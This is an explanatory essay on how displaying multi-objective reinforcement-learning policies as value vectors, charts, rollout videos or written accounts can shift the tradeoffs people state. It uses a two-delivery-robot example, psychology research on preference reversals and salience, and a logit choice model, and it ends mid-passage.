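# How the way policies are displayed changes the tradeoffs people state

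## Policies with several objectives and the formats in which people see them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually software that controls a robot or a simulated character, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward, which is given as a number. Most of the field works with a single reward, but real tasks seldom have a single aim. The operators of a hydroelectric dam want power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, and a release schedule that does well on one of these often does worse on another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps such aims separate. It produces many ways of running the dam, each with a different balance between the aims, and leaves a person to pick one. That person might see the options as a table of numbers, a chart, a video or a description in words. The format may itself affect which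 balance the person says they want, and research scattered across fields from psychology to robotics bears on how much it does.

A *policy* is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. An *objective* is one quantity on which a policy gets a score, such as speed or safety. A policy's *value vector* is the list of its average scores, one number per objective. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, write it as

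**v** = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …],

where each **r** is the list of rewards from one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, and a good deal turns on it.

In an invented example, delivery robot A takes 10 minutes per delivery and has 4 near-collisions per 100 deliveries, while robot B takes 14 minutes and has 1 per 100. Their value vectors are (10, 4) and (14, 1), and lower is better on both objectives. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B would dominate a third robot with 15 minutes and 2 near-collisions, because B is better on both objectives. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, so A and B are the Pareto-optimal policies among these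 three.

Someone who picks B accepts 4 more minutes per delivery in return for 3 fewer near-collisions per 100. That person will pay at least 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, minutes per delivery for each near-collision per 100 that B avoids. Someone who picks A will pay at most that. This price is a *tradeoff rate*, and the rate that a person's answers imply is their *stated tradeoff*. (Over 100 deliveries the same rate comes to 133 minutes of robot time per near-collision, which sounds like rather more.)

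### Why a person has to choose

Pareto optimality does not rank A against B. The common workaround is to merge the objectives into one weighted score before training. An engineer sets the weights, trains the agent, watches what it does, adjusts the weights and tries again. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that the engineer tries only a few of the many possible weightings, and has to guess both how each one will change the behaviour and what the real decision makers (a government, in the case of a dam) would want. They point to two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one merged reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. Mone and colleagues also note that a small change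 in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining.

Merging objectives works for anyone who can write down their preferences as a weighted sum in advance, as Hayes and colleagues acknowledge in their guide. But few people can, and the more complex the problem, the fewer. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose, in a way that depends on context. If so, the display they see while choosing is part of that context, and they may have no finished preference for it to distort.

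An algorithm first learns a set of policies, then a person selects one, and finally the agent executes it. Selection can be demanding. With five objectives, Osika and colleagues put the number of candidate solutions in the hundreds, while the decision maker usually wants one. Decision makers also usually have little information to help them select. According to *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), they typically choose by looking at the objective values.

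### Value vectors

A display of the two robots' value vectors consists of four numbers, which are exact averages in the original units. Readers can calculate the 1.33 from them with two subtractions and a division. The display leaves out how the robots move, what a near-collision looks like and how much deliveries vary. Robot B's value vector would be the same whether it took 14 minutes on every trip or 10 minutes on nine trips out of ten and 50 on the tenth.

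Leaving out the spread of outcomes can reverse a choice. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) compare two lotteries with outcomes on two objectives, where higher is better. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances, so its average is (3, 3). The second gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise, so its average is (1.9, 2.9). The first lottery has the higher average on both objectives. But suppose a person values each outcome at the sum of the squares of its two numbers. The first lottery is then worth 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 13 = 19 to them on average and the second 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 104 = 19.4, so they should take the second.

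*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a combined score of zero in every run. This can happen if, for instance, a run must yield value on both objectives to score above zero, and each of that policy's runs yields value on only one.

The reversals occur only when preferences are not a plain weighted sum of the objectives. They matter most when a policy runs once, as when a town builds one power plant or a patient has one chance at a treatment. For a robot that makes thousands of deliveries, the average delivery time may be nearly all its owner cares about when it comes to speed, but the average number of near-collisions is a less adequate summary of safety.

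### Charts

Charts turn the same numbers into lengths, positions, shapes or colours. *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Miettinen, 2014) reviews about twenty ways of drawing a small set of options. Her general rule is that a graphic should lose little information and add none by accident, though the second part is harder to follow than it looks.

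A bar chart of the two robots shows Robot A with 10 minutes and 4 near-collisions, and Robot B with 14 minutes and 1 near-collision. On a shared scale, the bars for minutes are much taller than those for near-collisions. If near-collisions are counted per 1,000 deliveries instead, their bars become 40 and 10, and Robot A's near-collision bar is by far the tallest on the chart. The usual remedy is to rescale each objective so that the best value among the Pareto-optimal policies becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. Miettinen thinks this is often worthwhile in charts when the ranges differ a lot, though she wants decision makers to have the original figures as well. With only two policies, rescaling hides the size of the tradeoff, because any Pareto-optimal pair with two objectives becomes (0, 1) and (1, 0). A robot that saved one second but had ten more near-collisions would produce the same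 chart.

A *parallel coordinates plot* (Miettinen calls the lines "value paths") has one vertical axis per objective and one line per policy. The robots' lines cross because A takes fewer minutes but has more near-collisions than B. If one robot's line were below the other's on both axes, that robot would dominate. The crossing makes the conflict obvious, but the steepness of the lines depends on how the designer scaled the axes, and with more than two axes, the plot's appearance also depends on their order.

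A *scatterplot matrix* is a grid of scatterplots, one for each pair of objectives. The robot example has only two objectives, so the grid is a single plot. A and B are points on it, and the slope of the line between them, in the units on the axes, is the tradeoff rate. With four objectives there are six pairs, so a viewer has to find the same policy in six plots, and a pattern that involves three objectives may not show in any of them. Both kinds of chart also get crowded. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *ParetoLens* how overlapping lines and dots make the charts hard to read, and they built an interactive tool to address this.

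A *radar chart* places the objectives on spokes around a centre and joins a policy's values into a polygon. Two objectives give only a line, so the robots would need a third, such as energy use, to be shown this way. Reordering the spokes changes the polygon's shape but not the scores, so a viewer who takes a big or lopsided polygon as a sign of quality is partly responding to the designer's ordering. A *heat map*, which Osika and colleagues list among the common displays, is a grid of coloured cells with, for example, a row for each policy and a column for each objective. The robots would need four cells. Viewers can quickly see which robot is worse on each objective, but it is hard to judge by how much unless the cells also show the numbers. Colours can also imply a judgement. Miettinen advises against colours that have a special meaning for the viewer, and red for near-collisions would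 be an obvious example.

Her survey ends without a winner. The experiments conflict, and she recommends offering the same data in several formats, the plain table among them.

Charts can show the range of outcomes as well as the average. Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, designed a tool for officials who must weigh infections against the cost of restrictions. It computes a set of Pareto-optimal policies, simulates each one many times, and plots the average course of infections and of that cost, with bands showing the range of likely outcomes. A similar band on delivery times would distinguish the steady version of Robot B from the one that occasionally takes 50 minutes.

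### Rollout videos and written accounts

A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy from start to finish. A video of Robot A might show it cutting close to people in a doorway, and a video of Robot B might show it waiting for them to pass. The pairs (10, 4) and (14, 1) don't describe this behavior, but a single video doesn't show how often it occurs. At least 96 of every 100 deliveries by Robot A involve no near-collision, so someone who watches one clip of each robot will most likely see two trips without a near-collision, one of them longer. Whoever picks the clips could also choose ones that show near-collisions.

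Mone and colleagues looked for cases where videos add information to scores. They computed which pairs of policies had similar value vectors but very different behaviour, then watched five runs of each policy in the pairs they selected. With a simulated one-legged hopper, one policy clearly lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. With a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, they could hardly see any difference. These are the researchers' own observations of pairs they had picked as extreme. Across the full sets of policies, those with similar scores mostly behaved similarly too (the measures of agreement, which have a maximum of 1, were about 0.99 for HalfCheetah and 0.95 for the hopper). Value vectors seem to be a fair guide to behaviour in these two tasks most of the time, but a person reading only the numbers could not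 spot the exceptions.

A *written account* can describe behaviour, report numbers or do both. Rajapakse and colleagues describe the HalfCheetah's options as long leaps, which are faster, and short strides, which use less energy. An account can also cover each objective separately. In the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues, a household robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why. If the objectives are merged into one score, the robot can answer only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. If they are kept separate, it can answer that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to almost nothing but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and reply that a bump to the dog matters less than the vase.

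A weakness of written descriptions is that they depend on what the writer chooses to say. "Robot B has three fewer near-collisions per hundred deliveries", "Robot B has a quarter of Robot A's near-collisions" and "Robot B is 40% slower per delivery" are all true. A description without numbers would leave the reader to guess the size of the difference.

### Display format and response format

The *display format* is the form in which a person sees the policies. The *response format* is the form in which they answer, which can be a choice between A and B, a rating for each, a ranking, or a weight on each objective. Rajapakse and colleagues use weights, where (0.75, 0.25) means that the first objective should count three times as much as the second.

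In *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016) separate how options are displayed from how users answer. Their "comparison card" shows two options as back-to-back bars, and the user answers A, B or equal. They note that other displays could replace the bars, including ones that do not show the numbers. Their software would still fit a model of the user's preferences from the same three possible answers. They could not test whether people would answer the same way with a different display, because their tests used formulas in place of users.

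A *format effect* is a difference in people's answers caused only by how the policies are displayed. To isolate one, a researcher has to use the same response format for every display. If one group rates videos and another chooses between value vectors, a difference between the groups could come from the display or from the response format.

### What studies measure

Studies of display formats record five rather different things.

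| Outcome | What the researcher records | With the two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct answers to questions about the policies | Does the person know which robot is faster, and by how much? |
| Effort | Time taken, or how hard the task felt | How long did the decision take? |
| Choice consistency | Agreement between the choice and the weights that the same person reported | Did someone who put most weight on safety pick B? |
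| Share choosing each option | The percentage of people who pick each policy | Did 40% pick B, or 60%? |
| Tradeoff rate | How much of one objective people give up for a unit of another | How many minutes is one near-collision worth? |

Only the share and the tradeoff rate bear directly on stated tradeoffs, though understanding is easily mistaken for them. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people each saw two kinds of summary of how a team of agents behaves. The researchers tested them with questions, paid a bonus for correct answers, and separately collected ratings of the summaries' quality. Better answers mean that a summary explained the team's behavior well, but they don't show whether its readers would want a different policy afterwards.

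Choice consistency is easier to misread because it sounds like a measure of preference, when it measures how well people's choices match their stated weights. Suppose a video of a near-collision leads people to put more weight on safety and also to pick Robot B more often. Their choices match their weights as well as before, so consistency is unchanged even though they now ask for a different balance. Conversely, a clearer chart may help each person match their choice to their weights while the overall split between A and B stays the same.

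If the share of people choosing Robot B rises from 40% to 60%, more people's answers imply a tradeoff rate of at least 1.33 minutes, but the rise doesn't show how much anyone's rate changed. Part of such a shift can also come from people choosing more or less carelessly. To measure a person's rate, a researcher has to vary the offer, for example by lengthening B's delivery time step by step until the person switches to A.

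## Psychological explanations of format effects

Most research on why people answer differently when the same options are presented differently predates the problem of choosing a trained policy. Its participants were mainly students and shoppers, and its options were things like second-hand dictionaries, job candidates and gambles. Five explanations from this research plausibly apply to policies, and several can operate in one display. None of the original experiments used policies, so any conclusions about the two delivery robots are inferences.

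### Objectives that are hard to judge alone

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested the effect of this difference by asking 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact one offered more. The second gap was weak (chance would produce one that large about one time in ten), but the reversal as a whole was highly significant. Everyone answered in dollars, so response format cannot explain the result.

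Hsee argues that an attribute is hard to evaluate when people cannot tell how good a value is without something to compare it with. Such an attribute has little influence when an option appears alone, but it gains weight when a second option provides a comparison.

He tested this with 202 students and two CD changers. One had less sound distortion (0.003%) and held 5 discs, and the other had more distortion (0.01%) and held 20. All the students learned that lower distortion is better. Half of them also learned that most changers on the market fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices that students offered:

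| | Clearer sound, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range of sound quality on the market removed the reversal. Students who saw the 20-disc changer alone were then willing to pay $79 less for it, because they could tell that its sound was near the bottom of that range.

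In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues found that students responded only weakly to a number when they had nothing to compare it with. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar test score. With no information about the test, raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 raised the average rating only from 5.13 to 5.84. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the same increase raised the rating from 3.04 to 8.30. When they knew only the average score, 1,250, the ratings fell into two groups, one for scores below the average and one for scores above it.

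The number of near-collisions per 100 deliveries is probably hard to judge without a comparison, like the number of entries in a dictionary, while most people can judge delivery times of 10 and 14 minutes. So the hypothesis predicts that people who see one robot at a time will tend to favor the faster Robot A, and that people who see both will give near-collisions more weight. Videos watched one after another fall in between. Hsee and colleagues treat seeing options separately and seeing them together as ends of a continuum, since a person who judges a later option may remember an earlier one.

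A chart axis that runs from the worst value to the best gives readers a range even when the chart shows a single policy, and that range can affect how large a difference seems. Hsee and colleagues expect two applicants with scores of 610 and 590 to seem further apart if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. By the same logic, adding a robot with 20 near-collisions to the chart would make the gap between 4 and 1 near-collisions feel smaller. Hsee and colleagues cite research in which range effects appeared only for unfamiliar quantities, and many objectives in reinforcement learning are unfamiliar to the people who must weigh them.

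One objection is that side-by-side viewing may favour whichever attribute people consider more important. Hsee replies that this cannot be the full explanation, because stating the range of distortion in the CD-changer experiment removed the reversal without making sound quality any more important. He accepts that other reversals may have other causes. A more serious limitation is that nearly all this work uses two options, while a set of Pareto-optimal policies may contain hundreds. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversal.

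The experiments do not establish whether people judge options better when they see them together or separately. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected examples of preference reversals in a 2018 paper, which Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) introduces. In one, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a candidate for Congress who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction tends to beat a candidate with no conviction who would create 1,000 jobs only when people compare the two. Seeing options together clearly works better when one dominates the other. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinnerware set valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and some broken ones, but people who saw both sets valued the larger one more. However,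 comparison can also magnify a difference that nobody would notice while living with only one option, as a town would after choosing which power plant to build.

### Choosing, matching and the units of the answer

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared two ways of asking for a tradeoff. In its best-known problem, a ministry can adopt one of two road-safety programmes. Programme X would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while Programme Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the people who had to choose took X, accepting a price of at least $614,000 per casualty avoided.

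In a task called *matching*, other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. For example, someone who answers that X would be as good as Y if X cost $30 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. Only about 4% of the answers implied a preference for X.

The proposed explanation is the *prominence effect*. When people choose, they give extra weight to the most important attribute, here human lives, because being better on that attribute is a simple reason to pick an option. Matching requires them to think in quantities, so they give the other attribute more weight than they do when choosing. The experiments in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding. People more often favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they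 chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched or named a sum of money. Rating the options gave results in between.

Tversky's related *compatibility* hypothesis is that an attribute counts for more when it is compatible with the form of the answer. In the classic evidence, many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but set a higher selling price on the second. The dollar amount of the win counts for more in pricing than in choosing because a price is also in dollars.

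Both ideas mainly concern the response format, but they also have consequences for displays. Suppose safety is the prominent objective for a robot's owner. The owner may well pick Robot B when asked to choose, but may answer 12 minutes when asked how long B's deliveries could take before A became just as good. That answer implies a rate of 0.67 minutes per near-collision and a preference for A. A slider marked in minutes may draw attention to minutes in the same way. A written account such as "safer but slower" also seems likely to encourage the qualitative reasoning that goes with choice, and a table seems likely to make it easier to reason in quantities, though these experiments did not vary the display to test this.

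The evidence from bets has a rival explanation, because people usually choose between two bets but price them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports experiments in which participants preferred riskier gambles when they saw them separately and safer ones when they saw them together, whether they chose or named prices. Seeing one bet at a time may therefore cause part of the apparent effect of answering in dollars. This explanation does not apply to the road-safety problem. As Hsee points out, people who match see both options, so choosing and matching can differ even when both options are visible.

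### Layout and the effort of comparing

A table of ten robots can be read robot by robot or objective by objective, and its layout makes one of these easier. Bettman and Kakkar reported in 1977 that shoppers tended to gather product information brand by brand when it was grouped by brand, and attribute by attribute when it was grouped by attribute. Kleinmuntz and Schkade later explained such results as a tradeoff between effort and accuracy. On their account, people have several strategies for deciding, and a display changes how much effort each one takes, so people shift towards the strategies it makes easier.

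A change of strategy can change the stated tradeoff. Take a person who, if they weighed everything, would pay 1 minute per delivery for each near-collision avoided per 100. In minutes, Robot A then costs them 10 + 4 = 14 and Robot B costs 14 + 1 = 15, so they should pick A. Now suppose the near-collision figures for ten robots stand together in a column, sorted. The quickest way to shorten the list is to strike out every robot with more than 2. That removes A, and the person ends up with B or something like it. An observer would infer a rate of at least 1.33 minutes, although the person never traded minutes against near-collisions at all. (Psychologists call weighing *compensatory*, because a good score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another, and they call cutoffs like this one *non-compensatory*.)

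Vessey's theory of *cognitive fit* (1991) holds that people solve problems faster and more accurately when the display suits the kind of question. Tables suit questions about exact values, such as how many more minutes B takes, and graphs suit questions about relationships, such as whether faster robots tend to be less safe. The theory was meant to explain why some studies had found tables better and others had found graphs better. It covers performance on questions with right answers, which is understanding in the terms used earlier. Choosing a tradeoff has no right answer, so the theory predicts format effects on choices only indirectly, through what people learn from the display before they choose.

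Experiments on choice find that layout affects how people decide. *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies* recorded which information participants looked at and how they evaluated it as they made choices with different graphical formats and tasks, and found that format made a difference. *The Effects of Attribute Concreteness* (2014) concludes that merchants can influence choices merely by changing how attributes appear or how products are initially sorted.

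The effect of format depends on the task. *Analyzing the effect of information format and task on cutoff search strategies* (1994) derives the most efficient search strategies for shoppers who use cutoffs. Format determined the best strategy when the task was to screen a whole set of products, but not when it was to take the first acceptable one. A laboratory experiment supported most of this analysis. Narrowing down a few hundred policies is screening, so layout may matter most at a stage that reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat as preliminary.

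The effort account predicts that layout effects shrink when the stakes justify more work and grow when people are tired, hurried or paid by the item. The operators of a dam might therefore put more work into reorganising a bad table than someone making a casual choice. But the account does not predict that layout effects vanish for experts, since reorganising several hundred policies in one's head is hard for anyone.

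### What stands out

Salience is the tendency of some things to attract attention whatever a person is trying to do. In *Salience* (2021), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer review research that traces this tendency to contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to what a person remembers, and prominence in the display. They argue that salience distorts choices by drawing attention away from a person's goals or from some attributes of the options.

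Their models turn contrast into a number. A simple version measures how far a value x stands out from a reference value r, such as the average of the options on show, as

|x − r| ÷ (x + r).

The robots' average delivery time is 12 minutes, which gives a contrast of 2 ÷ 22 = 0.09 for A and 2 ÷ 26 = 0.08 for B. The average number of near-collisions is 2.5, which gives a contrast of 0.23 for A and 0.43 for B, so near-collisions stand out. A designer could just as truthfully report deliveries without a near-collision, 96 for A and 99 for B. Their contrast with the average of 97.5 is less than 0.01, so delivery time would stand out instead.

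In these models, the attribute that stands out keeps its full weight and the other loses some. Suppose the loss is 30% (an invented figure), and take the same person who would accept 1 extra minute to avoid a near-collision. They compare the same two policies under each display and pick the one with the lower weighted total. When the display shows near-collisions, minutes lose weight, so A totals 0.7 × 10 + 4 = 11, B totals 0.7 × 14 + 1 = 10.8, and they pick B. When it shows safe deliveries, near-collisions lose weight, so A totals 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 12.8, B totals 14 + 0.7 × 1 = 14.7, and they pick A.

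Bordalo and colleagues say that this approach explains several known oddities of choice, including framing effects and the influence of other options on the menu. A critic could object that an approach this broad counts whatever turned out to influence people as salient. Their answer is that the formula sets the contrast before anyone chooses, so its predictions can be wrong. This works for numbers, but the formula leaves out the colour, size and position of elements in a chart, and the movement and sudden noises in a video. For these features, the theory predicts little more than that a near-miss with a pedestrian will hold attention better than an uneventful trip.

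The direction of cause is also hard to establish, because people look longer at what they already care about. Experimenters can settle this by assigning the emphasis at random while keeping the data fixed, for example by recolouring part of a chart. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the type of chart. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2021) found in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* that bar charts weakened the effect of a decoy, an inferior option whose presence makes a similar one look better.

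### Reading about rare events and living through them

Someone with a table can read that Robot A has 4 near-collisions per 100 deliveries, while someone who watches a dozen videos has to work that out by watching. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied the same contrast with gambles in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students in Haifa choices from a set of six problems. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

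One problem offered either an 80% chance of 4 points (otherwise nothing) or 3 points for certain. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had clicked. Another problem offered either a 10% chance of 32 points or 3 points for certain, and 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with only 20% of the clickers. In both problems, the readers chose as if the rare outcome (getting nothing in the first, winning 32 points in the second) was more likely than it was, as *prospect theory*, the leading psychological account of risky choice, predicts. The clickers chose as if it was less likely than it was. The average gap over all six problems was 36 percentage points.

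Hertwig and colleagues found two causes of the difference between choices from description and choices from experience. Students clicked a median of only 15 times in total, so they often missed the rare outcome, and 18 of the 25 who tried the 32-point gamble never saw a 32. Students also relied on recent outcomes. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of choice need separate theories.

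For the robots, this predicts that people who read the near-collision rates will take them seriously, while many people who watch videos will see nothing go wrong and pick the faster robot.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that the clickers had faced a different problem. Someone who has seen only zeros from a button has no rare event to underweight. Fox and Hadar recomputed each gamble in the original data using the frequencies each student had seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, at about the same rate as the choices from description. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed frequencies closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory fitted 63% of choices when applied to these estimates, against 40% with the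 true probabilities. Fox and Hadar concluded that small samples, rather than psychology, explain almost all of the gap.

Later work agrees that sampling error is the main cause of the gap, but not that it explains the gap almost entirely. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The largest body of evidence, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), covers more than 70,000 choices. It found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, far below the original 36. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they had missed at least one possible outcome. Some gap remained even when sampling error was practically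 absent.

The meta-analysis also found that the gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. Both robots risk near-collisions, and most pairs of policies that anyone would want to compare are also gambles. The early experiments therefore probably overstate the gap between a table and a set of videos, except where one policy has a guarantee that the other lacks.

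The gap that remains after correcting for small samples may even run the other way. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, report that in two earlier analyses people gave too much weight to rare events they had seen for themselves, and more than they gave to rare events they had read about. So a viewer whose dozen clips happen to include a near-collision could come away more worried than a reader of the table, while most other viewers come away less worried.

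Tiede and colleagues then ran two experiments in which some participants read about one option and sampled the other. People who only read and people who only sampled differed in the usual ways. Participants in the mixed group weighted outcomes and probabilities in the same way for both options and showed no bias towards either. They seem to have evaluated both options on the same terms to compare them. An interface that shows one policy as numbers and another as videos might therefore distort stated tradeoffs less than one would fear, if there are enough videos to represent the policy.

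### Do formats distort a tradeoff or help people form one?

Classical decision theory assumes that a person has a definite order of preference, which different procedures can reveal. If so, a format effect is a measurement error. Many psychologists hold instead that people often construct a preference while answering. According to Tversky, perhaps the main evidence for this view is the many cases in which logically equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers.

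The road-safety problem is the best case for the view that people construct their preferences when asked. If each participant had a fixed price per casualty avoided, those with a price above $614,000 should favour X however the question is asked, and those below it should favour Y. Careless answers cannot explain the result, since carelessness pushes a split towards 50–50 and so could not turn 4% into 67%. A lack of information also explains little, since the people who matched knew everything the choosers knew except the one number they had to supply. If participants did have fixed prices, at least one of the two procedures missed them by a wide margin, and the data don't show which.

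The best evidence for stable preferences comes from studies that compared displays. Students who saw one CD changer at a time offered prices that contradicted those of students who saw both, but once they learned what range of distortion was normal, the prices agreed to within $9. People who learned about gambles by clicking buttons seemed to have a different attitude to risk from people who read descriptions, but much of the difference disappeared once Fox and Hadar allowed for the outcomes each person had seen. On this evidence, people had reasonably stable preferences, and the poorer displays kept them from applying those preferences to the facts.

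Someone who favours the construction explanation can answer that choosing a range is itself a choice of format. The distortion range covered most CD changers on the market, which was an obvious reference group, but near-collisions have no obvious group. The range could cover the policies that the algorithm found, the robots now on sale, or human couriers, and how large a difference of 3 per 100 looks would depend on which group was used.

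The two cases concern different things, so both may hold. Changes of display have mostly altered what people knew or noticed, and better information has brought their answers back together. Changes in the question have moved answers even when the information was nearly the same. People also seem to have clearer existing views on some parts of the task than on others. Nearly everyone already thinks fewer near-collisions are better, but few have already decided how many minutes avoiding one is worth. The students who rated an unfamiliar test score show that knowing which direction is better gives little guidance on its own.

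The disagreement affects how designers can evaluate formats. If the owner of the robots already has a tradeoff rate, a designer can look for the format that recovers it, and can test formats on people whose rates are known from elsewhere. If the owner works out the rate while looking at the screen, there is no existing rate to recover, and the designer has to judge formats by another standard, such as whether owners stand by their choice after seeing the same robots in another form.

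## A choice model that separates changed priorities from noise and missing information

Suppose some people read the two delivery robots' scores in a table, others watch clips of the robots, and the viewers pick Robot A more often than the readers do. The clips may have made people care less about safety, made them answer more carelessly, or left them unaware that Robot A has more near-collisions. A designer would want to respond differently in each case, but the share of people who pick A doesn't show which explanation is right. Given the right data, a standard model of choice can distinguish the three. Economists call it the *logit* model, and machine learning researchers know a close relative as the *Bradley–Terry* model.

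### What choices can identify

In the model, the probability that a person picks A over B in a given display format is

P(A over B) = σ(s × [w₁ × (M_B − M_A) + w₂ × (N_B − N_A)]).

M is a robot's minutes per delivery and N its near-collisions per 100 deliveries, both as the person perceives them after seeing the display. The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much the person minds one more minute and one more near-collision. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Choice sensitivity, s, is how reliably the person picks the robot they value more. At s = 0 they pick at random, and at a very high s they almost always pick the one they value more. Changing the display format could alter s, the weights, or the perceived M and N.

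Sensitivity multiplies both weights, so choices depend only on the products a = s × w₁ and b = s × w₂. Each robot's penalty is a × minutes + b × near-collisions per 100, and the probability of picking robot A is the logistic function of B's penalty minus A's. Someone with s = 1 and weights of 0.3 and 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as someone with s = 2 and weights of 0.15 and 0.25. *logitr* (2022), which describes a software package for fitting such models, notes that infinitely many combinations of weights and noise produce the same choice probabilities. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, face the same problem when they estimate how reliable individual crowdworkers are. They settle it by convention, rescaling item scores to a standard size and adjusting every worker's sensitivity to compensate.

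The tradeoff rate is b ÷ a. The sensitivity s cancels, so the rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67 minutes per near-collision, whatever convention is used to set s. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) makes the same point about travellers who trade money against time. If a higher income scales a traveller's sensitivity to everything by the same factor, the price they put on an hour stays the same. If it scales only their sensitivity to money, the price changes. A display format can also have either effect, but it changes the tradeoff people want only if it changes their sensitivity to one attribute relative to another.

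The ratio does not show which weight changed. Suppose a table yields a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, and clips yield 0.4 for both. The clips may have made people care more about minutes and less about near-collisions. Or w₁ may have stayed at 0.3 while w₂ fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and sensitivity rose by a third. Both explanations fit every choice equally well.

### The two robots in numbers

For a person with a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, Robot A scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and Robot B scores 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.7, where lower is better. The person picks A with probability σ(−0.3), or 43%.

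If a format changes their priorities so that a and b are both 0.4, the disutility is 5.6 for A and 6 for B, and they pick A 60% of the time. Their tradeoff rate has dropped from 1.67 to 1, below the 1.33 at which they would pick each robot equally often.

If a format halves their sensitivity instead, a falls to 0.15 and b to 0.25. The costs are 2.5 and 2.35, and they pick A 46% of the time. Cutting sensitivity further brings this closer to 50% but never above it, because a positive s can shrink the difference in cost but can't reverse its sign. Noise alone therefore cannot move one person from picking A less than half the time to picking it more than half.

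If the weights stay at 0.3 and 0.5 but the person sees no near-collisions, Robot A seems to have a penalty of 3 and Robot B a penalty of 4.2, so they pick A 77% of the time. The percentage is the same whether they believe both robots have 0, 2 or 10 near-collisions per 100, because only the perceived difference between the robots affects the choice.

A researcher can't estimate a rate from a single pair of robots. The 43% implies that 4a − 3b = −0.3, but a = 0.15 and b = 0.3 satisfy this equation as well as the true values do. The researcher needs at least one more pair with a different exchange between the objectives. If Robot C takes 12 minutes and has 3 near-collisions, the baseline person picks A over C 52% of the time. This implies that 2a − b = 0.1, and only a = 0.3 and b = 0.5 satisfy both equations. The table gives the values a researcher would fit in each case by assuming that people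 know the robots' true scores.

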